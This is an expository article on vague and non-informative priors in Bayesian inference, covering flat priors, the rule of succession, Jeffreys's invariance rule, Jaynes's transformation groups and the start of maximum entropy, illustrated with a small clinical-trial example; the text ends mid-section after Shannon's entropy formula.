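# Vague and Non-Informative Priors: Invariance, Maximum Entropy and Inference from Small Samples

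## Bayesian updating and the principle of indifference

Bayesian inference uses a probability distribution to describe what someone knows about an unknown quantity, such as the average height of a population, the effect of a drug or the failure rate of a machine part. It updates that distribution by a fixed rule when data arrive. The prior is the distribution before the data arrive. Sometimes earlier studies or expert knowledge supply one. When they supply little information, many analysts use a "vague" prior, spread so widely that it should hardly affect the result, or a "non-informative" prior, which a formal rule produces with the aim of expressing ignorance or adding as little information as possible. People have disputed for more than two centuries whether any distribution can be non-informative.

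The dispute matters in practice because such priors are common. In their review *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman (1996) observed that most Bayesians professed a subjectivist philosophy, on which a prior records a person's own beliefs, but most Bayesian analyses used priors produced by a formula.

### Updating an unknown probability

Suppose a clinic tries a new treatment on four patients and one recovers. Let p be the unknown probability that the treatment works for a patient of this kind, n the number of patients and k the number of recoveries. Bayes' theorem, which Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out in its general form, reads for this case:

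posterior(p) = likelihood(p) × prior(p) ÷ (the integral of likelihood × prior over all values of p)

The likelihood is the probability of the data for each value of p. It is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) here, because each recovery contributes a factor p and each failure a factor 1 − p. The posterior is the distribution over p given the data. The divisor only rescales the posterior so that its total is 1.

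The arithmetic is easiest with a prior from the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), with a and b positive. Multiplying this density by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior density is proportional to p^(a+k−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1), and the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). A family of priors is called conjugate when the posterior always belongs to the same family, as it does here.

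The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is the recovery rate when the n real patients are pooled with a + b imaginary ones, a of whom recovered. A doctor who expects the treatment to work about half the time, and is as confident as if that view came from 20 earlier patients, can use Beta(10, 10). One recovery in four patients then moves the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.46. A colleague who starts from Beta(1, 1) gets 0.33. If 100 of 400 patients had recovered, the choice between these priors would hardly matter, because the estimates would be 0.26 and 0.25.

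Beta(1, 1) is flat on the scale of p because it has the same density at every p between 0 and 1, but it may not be flat on another scale. A prior is vague when it carries little weight relative to the data, so a flat prior need not be vague. The flat prior on p carries as much weight as two patients, which is a lot when the data come from only four. (Some people instead count the flat prior as zero patients, so that Beta(a, b) holds a − 1 successes and b − 1 failures. Either way of counting depends on which prior is taken to represent ignorance.) Similarly, for an unknown mean, if single measurements have variance 1 and a normal prior has variance 100, the prior carries as much weight as one hundredth of a measurement.

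Widening that bell-shaped prior without limit leads to a flat density over the whole number line. Its total mass is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper; a proper prior has total mass 1. The Haldane prior, proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), is an improper prior for a probability and corresponds to Beta(0, 0), with no imaginary patients. Bayes' theorem can still give a proper posterior from an improper prior, since the data may make the divisor finite. After one recovery in four patients, the Haldane prior gives the proper posterior Beta(1, 3). The posterior is proper only if the data include at least one recovery and one failure.

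How much the choice of prior matters depends on the amount of data per parameter. Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. Four hundred patients are plenty for estimating a single success probability, but if they are spread over 200 hospitals, each with its own success probability, there are an average of two patients per parameter.

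### Equal probability for equal ignorance

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is to give equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Jacob Bernoulli reasoned this way about balls in an urn in 1713. In *Essay on probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule to define probability as the share of favourable cases among all the cases about which we are "equally undecided". According to *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the idea, Johannes von Kries called it the principle of insufficient reason in 1886, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921.

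Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), published after his death, applies the principle of indifference to an unknown probability p. His friend Richard Price explained in a covering letter that Bayes had first meant to assume that p is as likely to lie in one interval as in any other of the same length, but then worried that not everyone would find this reasonable. Bayes therefore proved his theorem for a physical set-up in which the assumption holds by construction. Someone throws a ball onto a level table, and the place where it stops fixes a line across the table. They then throw a second ball n times, and each throw counts as a success if the ball stops on a given side of the line. The line is equally likely to fall anywhere on the table, so the prior on p is flat.

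In a separate note, the Scholium, Bayes extends his argument from the table to an event about which we know nothing. Before anyone throws a ball on the table, every possible number of successes in n throws has the same probability. In modern notation, the probability of k successes is the integral of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) over p from 0 to 1, where C(n, k) counts the orders in which k successes can occur. This integral equals 1/(n + 1) for every k. Bayes argues that we also have no reason to expect one count of successes more than another for an unknown event, so we may treat it like the table.

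Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, emphasized this in 1982. He read Bayes as arguing from the number of successes, which anyone can observe, rather than spreading his ignorance over the hidden quantity p. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, reports that Stigler, and A. W. F. Edwards before him, thought this protected Bayes from the best-known objection to flat priors, the problem of scales described below. A count of recoveries stays the same whether the analyst writes the unknown as a probability or as odds.

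Bayes did not rule out that other priors might also make every count equally likely. Murray (1930) proved in *Note on a Scholium of Bayes* that only the flat prior does so for every n. If the counts are equally likely, the probability of n successes in n trials is 1/(n + 1). That probability is the average of p^n under the prior, so the condition fixes all the prior's moments, and only the flat distribution has those moments. The proof relies on the condition holding for every n. Indifference about the result of a single trial implies only that the average of p is one half, which is true of Beta(10, 10) as well as Beta(1, 1).

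### The rule of succession

Laplace came to the same prior independently, in a 1774 memoir that Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes as the first widely read presentation of the method. Laplace used the prior to predict. After k successes in n trials the flat prior has become Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the probability of success on the next trial is the mean of that distribution:

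(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. The clinic's fifth patient has a probability of 2/6, or one in three, of recovering.

The rule's most famous use also brought it ridicule. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that critics usually left out the next sentence, in which Laplace adds that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes days and seasons. His figure applies to a person who knows only the count. It is harder to decide what the rule should give after an unbroken run. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) examines this question for mathematical conjectures with no known exception, and the section on one unknown and few observations returns to it.

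Zabell also describes a version without a hidden probability. An urn holds N balls, each black or white, and every possible number of black balls is equally likely. If the first m balls drawn are all black, the next is black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the value of N. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, published a general form of this result in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad derived it again in 1918. But the probability that all N balls are black is only (m + 1)/(N + 1). After 100 black balls from an urn of 1,000, the next ball is black with probability 0.99, and the whole urn is black with probability about 0.10. Philosophers who had hoped that probability would justify general laws took this as a serious setback. The low probability follows from the prior, which gave an all-black urn a probability of 1/1,001.

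### Two ways to get a different answer

Someone who has no idea whether there is life in orbit around Sirius may list two possibilities, life and no life, and give each a probability of 1/2. If the same person instead lists three possibilities (planets with life, planets without life, and no planets) and gives each an equal probability, the probability of life falls to 1/3, although they have learned nothing.

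The same problem arises in the treatment trial, where it affects Bayes's own argument. Four patients can produce 16 different records of success and failure. Equal ignorance about the five possible counts of recoveries gives each count a probability of 1/5, so each of the four records with exactly one recovery has a probability of 1/20. Equal ignorance about the records gives each a probability of 1/16. This second assignment fits a fair coin, with p known to be exactly one half. Under it, the fifth patient has an even chance of recovery however the first four fared, so anyone who started with it could never learn from the data. Stigler's defence therefore meets the objection about scales but does not settle why equal ignorance should apply to counts rather than records.

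The probabilities a flat prior gives depend on the scale on which it is flat. With a flat prior on p, the probability that p is below 0.5 is 0.5. But the clinic might care about pairs of patients, and the probability that the treatment works for both members of a pair is p². Someone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either. If the prior is flat on p² instead, the probability that p is below 0.5 is 0.25, because p is below 0.5 exactly when p² is below 0.25.

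R. A. Fisher, the most influential statistician of his time, pressed this objection in 1922. He later declared the whole theory "founded upon an error", to be "wholly rejected", and Aldrich counts him among those who drove it out of favour for decades. The mathematics behind the objection is the rule for changing variables. If η = g(θ), the density of η is the density of θ divided by the slope of g, so a flat density stays flat only where that slope is constant. Robert Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, works out the consequence for log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale that statisticians use at least as readily as p. Flat on log-odds is the Haldane prior on p. For the clinic the three choices compare as follows:

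| Prior flat on | Same prior on p | Mean of p after 1 recovery in 4 | Probability that p < 0.5 after 1 in 4 | Mean of p after 100 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Beta(1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.251 |
| p² | Beta(2, 1) | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.253 |
| log-odds | Beta(0, 0), improper | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.250 |

With 400 patients the choice of scale is harmless. With four it moves the estimate from a quarter to more than two fifths.

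Changing the scale raises the same difficulty as changing the list of possibilities. A flat prior on p amounts to dividing the range from 0 to 1 into many steps of equal width, say 100, and giving each the same probability. Fifty of those steps lie below p = 0.5. Dividing the range of p² into 100 equal steps gives a different list, with only 25 steps below p = 0.5. Its first step covers every p from 0 to 0.1, a range that took up ten steps on the old list. Choosing a scale therefore means choosing a list, just as splitting "no life" into two entries does. The principle of indifference can distribute probability only over a list that has already been chosen, and complete ignorance gives no basis for choosing one.

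Defenders of the principle have proposed ways to choose which alternatives it should treat as equally probable. Laplace's advice, as Wolpert reports it, was to pick the scale on which a flat prior is most plausible. This is sensible but requires knowledge that the principle was meant to do without. Von Kries, who named the principle and was one of its sharper critics, fell back on a stricter version, in which alternatives are equally probable when we know something about them and that knowledge is balanced between them. This works for dice, whose six faces are physically alike, but offers little help with a new drug. Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* uses explanatory priority to choose between rival applications of the principle. On that view, the treatment's success probability p has a better claim to a flat prior than the possible records of results,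 since p helps to explain which record occurs. Huemer calls the solution partial, and it is hard to see how it would choose between p and log-odds, since neither explains the other. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so, which makes the principle a description of a judgement already made rather than a source of probabilities.

Harold Jeffreys looked for a rule for choosing priors that gives the same inference whichever scale the parameter is measured on. Advocates of maximum entropy write what they know as constraints and, among the distributions that satisfy them, choose the one with the greatest Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. José Bernardo and James Berger's reference priors maximise the information expected from the data. Subjectivists use actual beliefs instead of trying to express ignorance, and people who use weakly informative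 priors include just enough knowledge to exclude absurd values. Others keep a whole set of priors and report how far the conclusions vary across it. Proponents of these approaches disagree about whether ignorance determines one distribution or the choice is only a convention, whether the prior may depend on the planned experiment, and whether a single distribution can represent ignorance at all. These disagreements change the numerical results when data are few.

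## Priors chosen for invariance: Jeffreys's rule and transformation groups

With flat priors, the conclusions from the clinic's trial depended on whether the analyst worked with the success probability p or its log-odds. That is a choice of notation, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it is hard to defend a method whose conclusions depend on it. A rule for expressing ignorance should lead two analysts to the same conclusions even if they apply it on different scales.

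A prior density cannot keep the same shape on every scale, but it can represent the same probabilities. An analyst can apply the rule to p and convert the resulting prior to log-odds, or apply the rule to log-odds directly. Jeffreys required both routes to give the same prior, as Duke University's lecture notes *Notes 12. The Jeffreys Prior* explain.

### Fisher information and Jeffreys's rule

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, wanted statistical methods that working scientists could use. In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, Jeffreys (1946) published a rule for constructing priors that are invariant under reparameterisation. The rule uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of a parameter.

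Let f(x | θ) be the probability of an observation x when the parameter is θ. The slope of log f with respect to θ shows how strongly x favours slightly larger values over θ. If θ is the true value, this slope averages zero over the possible observations. Its average square is the Fisher information:

I(θ) = E[(d/dθ log f(X | θ))²]

For one patient, let x be 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure. Then log f is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), and its slope in p is (x − p)/(p(1 − p)). The average of (x − p)² is p(1 − p), so the information is 1/(p(1 − p)). That is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01, where a small change in p makes a large proportional difference to the expected number of recoveries. For n independent patients, the information is n times as large.

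Jeffreys's rule takes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

With several parameters the information is a matrix, and the rule uses the square root of its determinant.

The proof of invariance for one parameter needs only the chain rule. Let η = h(θ) be the same unknown on another scale, where h is smooth and always rising or always falling. The slope of log f in θ equals its slope in η times h′(θ). Squaring and averaging gives I_θ(θ) = h′(θ)² I_η(η), and taking square roots gives

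√I_η(η) = √I_θ(θ) ÷ |h′(θ)|

The left side is the prior obtained by applying Jeffreys's rule to η. The right side is the prior obtained by applying the rule to θ and then changing variables to η. They are equal, so the order of the steps does not matter.

Under Jeffreys's rule, the probability that p is below 0.5 is 0.5 by symmetry, and an analyst who works with p² throughout also gets 0.5.

### Equal mass for equally distinguishable values

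*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) retraces Jeffreys's argument in *Theory of Probability*, which began with measures of the difference between two probability distributions f and g. One of these is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up (f − g) log(f/g) over all possible data. Such a measure compares predictions about data, so it does not depend on how the distributions are parametrized. When f and g come from neighbouring values θ and θ′, the difference is approximately (θ − θ′)² I(θ). A small step dθ therefore has length √I(θ) dθ, and Jeffreys's rule gives each step prior mass in proportion to its length.

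For a success probability p, the distance from 0.50 to 0.60 on this measure is about the same as the distance from 0.01 to 0.04. A trial just large enough to distinguish recovery rates of 50% and 60% would also be roughly large enough to distinguish 1% from 4%. Jeffreys's rule gives both intervals a prior probability of about 0.064, while a flat prior on p gives them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.03.

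This makes the Jeffreys prior uniform when the distance between parameter values is measured by how distinguishable they are. The prior is also flat in the ordinary sense on the scale where the information is constant. For a success probability p, that scale is the arcsine of √p. George Box and George Tiao recommended such scales in 1973 because on them different data shift the likelihood without changing its shape, at least approximately. Kass and Wasserman report that this property is exact for very few families, essentially the normal and the gamma when the parameter can take any value on the real line.

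Invariance alone does not select Jeffreys's rule. Kass and Wasserman point out that the same geometric construction, applied to other measures of difference between distributions, gives other priors that are just as invariant. Choosing a flat prior on p and converting it to other scales also gives the same conclusions on every scale. Robert and colleagues find that Jeffreys gave almost no reason for his choice beyond invariance and consistency. The rule therefore depends on a further claim, that ignorance means spreading belief evenly over values that data can distinguish. The main objection to the rule arises because how well data can distinguish values depends on the planned experiment.

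### The standard cases

For a success probability p and a fixed number of trials, Jeffreys's rule gives a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). This prior carries as much weight as one extra patient, counted as half a recovery and half a failure. After one recovery in four patients, the posterior mean is 0.30, between the 0.33 from the flat prior and the 0.25 from the Haldane prior. Jeffreys thought the Haldane prior too extreme, and by the end of his discussion he called both it and the flat prior "rather unsatisfactory".

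For the mean μ of n normal measurements with known standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is n/σ². It does not depend on μ, because the measurements give an equally precise estimate of the mean whatever its value. Jeffreys's prior is therefore flat over the whole number line. This prior is improper, but the posterior is a proper normal distribution centred on the sample mean.

For an unknown standard deviation with a known mean, the information is 2n/σ², so the prior is proportional to 1/σ. It is flat on log σ, so a standard deviation between 1 and 10 has the same prior mass as one between 10 and 100. Jeffreys had already used 1/σ for positive quantities before he had a general rule. If σ has a density proportional to 1/σ, then v = σ² has a density proportional to 1/v, and the same holds for any other nonzero power of σ. This matters in physics because some experiments measure the electron's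 charge and others measure its square.

When the mean and the standard deviation are both unknown, the information matrix has n/σ² and 2n/σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square root of its determinant is proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys refused to use this prior. Suppose a scientist estimates several means that share one standard deviation. Every extra mean uses up some of the data, so less remains for estimating σ, and the uncertainty about each mean should grow. Under the general rule it does not. Kass and Wasserman's example has 30 measurements: for the same sample mean and the same pooled variance, the posterior for one mean is equally wide whether the scientist estimates one mean or ten. (With many means and few measurements of each, the rule fails badly enough to need separate treatment.)

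Jeffreys's remedy was to treat μ and σ as independent a priori, apply the rule to each with the other held fixed, and multiply the results, which gives 1/σ. With small samples, using this prior instead of the general rule's 1/σ² noticeably changes the answers. The remedy works, but it requires judging which parameters to treat separately, and the general rule was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Even in 1946, Jeffreys described the form he obtained for laws with a location and a scale parameter as having a "somewhat restricted" invariance.

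### Equivalent problems, equal priors

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that invariance under every change of parameter was the wrong requirement. The rules of probability already determine how a prior converts from one scale to another, but not the scale on which a simple form, such as a flat prior, applies. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, settled this by requiring, for consistency, that people assign the same prior "in two problems where we have the same prior information." The method is to find changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. A set of such changes that can be combined and reversed is called a group, hence the name transformation groups.

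The simplest case is an unknown location. One statistician records measurements x with unknown mean μ, and another records x + b, with mean μ + b. If both are wholly ignorant of the location, they face the same problem, so the same function f must describe both priors. Because the two priors also describe the same physical situation, the change of variables requires f(μ) = f(μ + b). This holds for every b only if f is flat.

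A similar argument applies to rates. Two observers count the same random events, such as radioactive decays, with watches that run at different speeds, so one finds a rate λ and the other finds qλ. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both should use the same prior density f. Then f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, so f must be proportional to 1/λ. Jeffreys's general rule gives 1/√λ when the experiment counts events over a fixed time, so two invariance arguments lead to different priors for one of the most common problems in physics. Jeffreys used 1/λ in one part of *Theory of Probability* and 1/√λ in another.

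For location and scale together, Jaynes considers the change μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, with each deviation from the mean multiplied by a. The distribution of the data keeps its form, so the problem looks the same. Area in the plane of μ and σ grows by the factor a, so the prior must satisfy

f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ)

Setting a = 1 shows that f does not depend on μ. Setting σ = 1 then shows that f is proportional to 1/σ, the prior that Jeffreys preferred.

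The resulting prior depends on the choice of transformation. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 1.8, then adds 32 to the mean. In general, a change of units gives μ′ = aμ + b and σ′ = aσ. Area in the (μ, σ) plane now grows by a factor of a², so the invariance condition becomes f(μ, σ) = a² f(aμ + b, aσ), and the solution is 1/σ², the prior that Jeffreys rejected. Jaynes's version instead stretches the data around their unknown mean, which nobody could do to real measurements without knowing μ.

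### Left and right Haar priors

The two solutions are called the left and right Haar priors, after the mathematician Alfréd Haar. A bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is the standard curve stretched by σ and then shifted by μ. A change of units adds another stretch and shift after these steps, and the left Haar prior, 1/σ², is the one that such changes leave unchanged. Starting from a different reference curve, say one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, adds a stretch and shift before these steps. The right Haar prior, 1/σ, is the one that stays the same when the reference curve changes. For μ alone or σ alone, the order of the steps makes no difference, so the left and right priors coincide.

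Most statisticians who use these priors choose the right Haar prior, for reasons that Kass and Wasserman collect. Cesáreo Villegas argued in 1981 that the prior should not depend on the standard curve, because that curve is an arbitrary choice of origin. Mervyn Stone showed that, under a condition on the group, the right Haar prior is the only choice whose posterior is a limit of posteriors from proper priors, in the sense that the posteriors become close for nearly all the data those proper priors predict. This matters because an improper prior is easiest to defend as shorthand for a very wide proper one. The right Haar prior also yields credible intervals that match confidence intervals in these problems.

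A weakness of these derivations is that they require the two analysts' priors to be equal, when proportional priors would lead to the same conclusions. An improper prior has no fixed total, and multiplying it by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. If the priors need only be proportional, 1/σ^k passes the change-of-units test for every k. Kass and Wasserman note that this weaker requirement admits a much larger class of priors. Symmetry is then no longer enough to determine the choice, which requires an argument like Stone's about how the posteriors behave.

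Jaynes also answered those who object to improper priors as such. He argued that ignorance of location covers only a limited range, because shifting an earthly problem from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula does not produce an equivalent problem. Within that range, the invariance argument determines the shape of the prior. He regarded the result as a starting measure, to which the analyst would add any other knowledge by maximum entropy.

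### Jaynes's route to the Haldane prior

For a success probability there is no obvious change of units. Jaynes instead imagined a large population whose members hold different beliefs about whether a trial will succeed, because they have read conflicting newspapers. Everyone then receives the same piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a person who had given success the probability θ moves to

θ′ = aθ/(1 − θ + aθ)

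where a is the ratio of the evidence's probability given success to its probability given failure. Jaynes called the population totally confused if the evidence moves individuals but leaves the overall spread of beliefs unchanged.

On the log-odds scale, the formula simply adds log a to each person's log-odds. The distribution of beliefs must then stay the same under any shift along that scale, so it is flat in log-odds, which makes it the Haldane prior. Jaynes then replaced the population with a single statistician who wants to estimate p.

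Jaynes thought the Haldane prior matched how scientists reason. A chemist who sees one small sample from an unlabelled jar dissolve in water concludes at once that the rest will dissolve, whereas the rule of succession gives only 2/3 for the next sample. Under the Haldane prior, one success moves nearly all the mass to success probabilities close to 1. One success and one failure turn the Haldane prior into exactly the flat prior. Jaynes therefore read the flat prior as the knowledge of someone who is sure that both outcomes are possible, and the Haldane prior as the state of knowledge before that.

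The last step is doubtful because it carries a symmetry among beliefs over to a fixed property of the treatment. In the story, θ is a person's degree of belief that a trial will succeed, and evidence rightly changes it. But p belongs to the treatment, and evidence changes only what people believe about it, so the symmetry need not apply to p. The interpretation of the flat prior is more useful, because an analyst can often tell whether both outcomes are already known to occur. In a drug trial they usually are.

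### Bertrand's chords

Joseph Bertrand's problem of 1889 was the standard example used against the principle of indifference. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is longer when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the circle's area, the answer is 1/4, because the inner circle has a quarter of the area. If the two ends are uniform along the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because the second end must land on the third of the circumference opposite the first.

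Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that 1/2 is the only correct answer to Bertrand's problem. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. The problem does not specify the observer's orientation or the circle's size and exact position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on them. Rotational invariance means that the density of chord midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre. Scale invariance limits this density to a multiple of r^(q−2) for some positive q. This rules out chords with uniformly distributed ends, because straws that had this property on one circle would lack it on a smaller circle inside. Invariance under small shifts of the circle forces q = 1, which rules out midpoints spread uniformly over the circle's area and leaves 1/2. Jaynes described this as applying indifference to problems, whose equivalence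 can be judged from their wording, rather than to events, which he thought required unreliable intuition.

Jaynes also tested the answer. He and Charles Tyler threw broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. He argued that anyone who consistently produced another distribution would produce different distributions on neighbouring circles, and that someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to do that.

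Critics replied that the symmetries alone do not determine the answer. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) describes a paper by Alon Drory, who derives all three classical answers from rotation, scale and translation, "using the exact same symmetries". To see how this could happen, suppose someone chooses a chord by spinning a pointer at the circle's centre twice and joining the two points it marks. The answer is then 1/3, and it stays 1/3 if we turn, enlarge or move the circle and pointer together. Jaynes's symmetries lead to 1/2 only if the straws fall without regard to where the circle is. That is plausible for thrown straws, and the 128 tosses are good evidence for it, but the phrase "at random" does not imply it.

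Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, classes Jaynes's solution as an attempt to show that the problem is well posed. The rival strategy, which Shackel associates with Louis Marinoff and argues against, is to say that Bertrand treated several different problems as one. Jaynes acknowledged that he could not see how to apply his method unambiguously to Richard von Mises's problem of finding the probability that a mixture contains at least three-quarters wine, given that it contains at least half. He suggested that this problem may leave so much unspecified that no distribution could respect every symmetry.

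### The stopping rule

A Jeffreys prior can change with the plan of the experiment. Suppose the clinic had planned to treat patients until one recovered, and the fourth was the first to recover. The likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)³, as it is when the clinic plans to treat four patients and one recovers. But the expected number of patients is now 1/p, and each carries information 1/(p(1 − p)), so the total information is 1/(p²(1 − p)). Jeffreys's rule therefore gives a prior proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), or Beta(0, 1/2). This prior is improper, and it puts more mass near zero than the fixed-plan prior does because a poor treatment would lead to a longer, more informative trial. The posterior mean is 0.22, compared with 0.30 under the fixed plan.

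| Unknown and plan | Jeffreys's general rule | Jaynes's transformation groups |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, fixed number of trials | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(0, 0) |
| Success probability, trials until a set number of successes | Beta(0, 1/2) | Beta(0, 0) |
| Rate, events counted over a fixed time | 1/√λ | 1/λ |
| Rate, waiting for a set number of events | 1/λ | 1/λ |
| Normal mean and standard deviation together | 1/σ² | 1/σ |

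The order in which someone processes the data can matter too. Suppose the clinic treats four patients, one of whom recovers, and then treats new patients until one recovers, which takes three. An analyst who derives the prior from the fixed-size trial and updates on all seven patients estimates the recovery rate at 0.31. An analyst who derives it from the second trial and updates on the same data gets 0.27. Applying the rule once to the combined plan gives 0.29. The order of Bayesian updating doesn't matter once the prior is fixed, but here each analyst's prior depends on which trial they start with.

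Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946–47, regarded this as a plain mistake. Lindley (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, points out that Fisher information is defined by averaging over possible data. Jeffreys had attacked ordinary significance tests for counting results that did not occur, yet his own rule averages over such results. Jeffreys thought of a chance as something real, and Lindley objects that ignorance of it "should not depend on how it was to be studied". Jeffreys's rule conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood of what was observed. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept the point and call the example the standard illustration of the conflict.

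Defenders can reply that the effect is small. Jeffreys thought that ordinary changes of prior make a difference "comparable with the effect of one extra observation", and the priors for the two plans here differ by the equivalent of half a patient. With 100 recoveries among 400 patients, the estimates differ by less than 0.001. This reply works for large trials but not for a trial of four patients. The effect can also be larger. Kass and Wasserman describe a time series in which each value is a multiple ρ of the last one plus noise, and there the Jeffreys prior for ρ depends on the planned length of the series.

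Another reply is to apply the rule once, to the whole planned programme, and use Bayes' theorem from then on. That removes the dependence on order, but the analyst must know in advance what experiments will follow. The prior also then describes a plan as well as a state of knowledge, so Lindley's criticism stands for anyone who thinks a prior should describe only knowledge.

### Relabelled data

Jaynes's priors do not depend on the stopping rule, because his arguments never average over possible data. But an example from the statistician Peter McCullagh shows that right Haar priors can depend on how the data are labelled. The example uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Like the normal distribution, it has a location μ and a scale σ.

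If X has a Cauchy distribution with location μ and scale σ, then 1/X also has a Cauchy distribution, with location μ/(μ² + σ²) and scale σ/(μ² + σ²). This means that one laboratory could record electrical resistance, another could record its reciprocal, conductance, and both could use a Cauchy model with unknown location and scale. Each uses the right Haar prior, which is proportional to one over the scale. The second laboratory's prior, converted to the first laboratory's parameters, is proportional to 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)), whereas the first laboratory's prior is proportional to 1/σ. The two laboratories therefore get different posteriors from the same measurements, only because one recorded resistance and the other conductance.

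The left Haar prior, 1/σ², passes this test, because converting it between the laboratories gives 1/σ² again. It is also the prior that Jeffreys's general rule yields for the Cauchy distribution. Jeffreys discarded it because it works badly when there are several means.

Jaynes's framework allows an answer. He held that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior until we specify the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one. A laboratory that regards resistance and conductance as equivalent should include the reciprocal among its transformations, and shifts, changes of unit and reciprocals together single out the prior 1/σ². A laboratory with reasons to treat shifts in resistance as special can keep 1/σ. This is consistent, but the laboratory must judge which problems are equivalent before it can derive a prior. Zabell's conclusion about the principle of indifference,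 that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be, also applies to the equivalence of problems.

### From ignorance to convention

In *Scientific Inference* (1931), Jeffreys wrote that on given data a proposition has "one and only one probability", and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. Kass and Wasserman trace how he moved away from this view, and the second edition (1957) omits the passage. In 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods, in which case scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. Later editions of *Theory of Probability* add that "in a different world" the International Research Council would decide the matter. When the subjectivist Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?"

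Jeffreys still insisted on equal probabilities for a finite number of hypotheses when there was no reason to prefer one, and he kept looking for the best rule for each kind of problem. But he no longer needed the prior to be the only correct expression of ignorance. It could be a convention like the kilogram, which lets people compare results even though it isn't the uniquely rational unit of mass.

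On this view Lindley's objection loses much of its force, because a convention may differ from one experimental plan to another without contradiction, provided nobody claims that it describes someone's beliefs. But if the prior is only an agreed standard, a posterior probability of 0.84 that the treatment works for fewer than half of patients is just the result of applying that standard, and a reader needs some further reason to believe it to that degree. Kass and Wasserman compare such priors to the default option in a computer package, to fall back on when there is too little information to choose otherwise. A reader may have reason to trust the default if it gives nearly the same posterior as any prior a sensible person would hold, which is easier to show with 400 patients than with four.

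Statisticians have not yet agreed on one non-informative prior. Robert and colleagues doubt they ever will, except by formally deciding to use Jeffreys's rule as a default, much as financial analysts share the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options without believing that it describes real markets. That decision would also have to cover the exceptions to the rule. Jeffreys kept his rule for a success probability and set it aside for a mean and standard deviation. For a correlation coefficient, he compared several candidates and could not say that any was better than a flat prior.

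## Priors chosen by maximum entropy

The invariance arguments apply when someone knows only what kind of quantity the unknown is, but most people know a little more. A clinic may know how well earlier drugs of the same type worked on average, and an engineer may know the mean lifetime of a machine part. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy turns such partial knowledge into a single prior by treating it as a set of constraints and choosing, from the distributions that satisfy them, the one with the greatest Shannon entropy.

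Jaynes argued against two schools. Orthodox statisticians accepted prior information only in the form of frequencies, so someone who knew that a parameter was at most 6 could still get a best estimate of 8 and a 90% interval from 7 to 9. Subjectivists let two people with the same information hold different priors, which Jaynes thought belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics. In the abstract of his 1957 paper, quoted in Metzger's *Information Theory and Maximum Entropy Inference*, Jaynes calls the maximum entropy estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

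The method can use only what Jaynes called testable information, meaning information that we can definitively check any proposed distribution against. "The parameter is below 6" is testable, and so is "there is at least a 90% probability that the parameter is above 10". A respected colleague's pleasure at the suggestion that the parameter might be large is also information, but it is not testable.

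### From constraints to a distribution

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the entropy of a distribution with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ as

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

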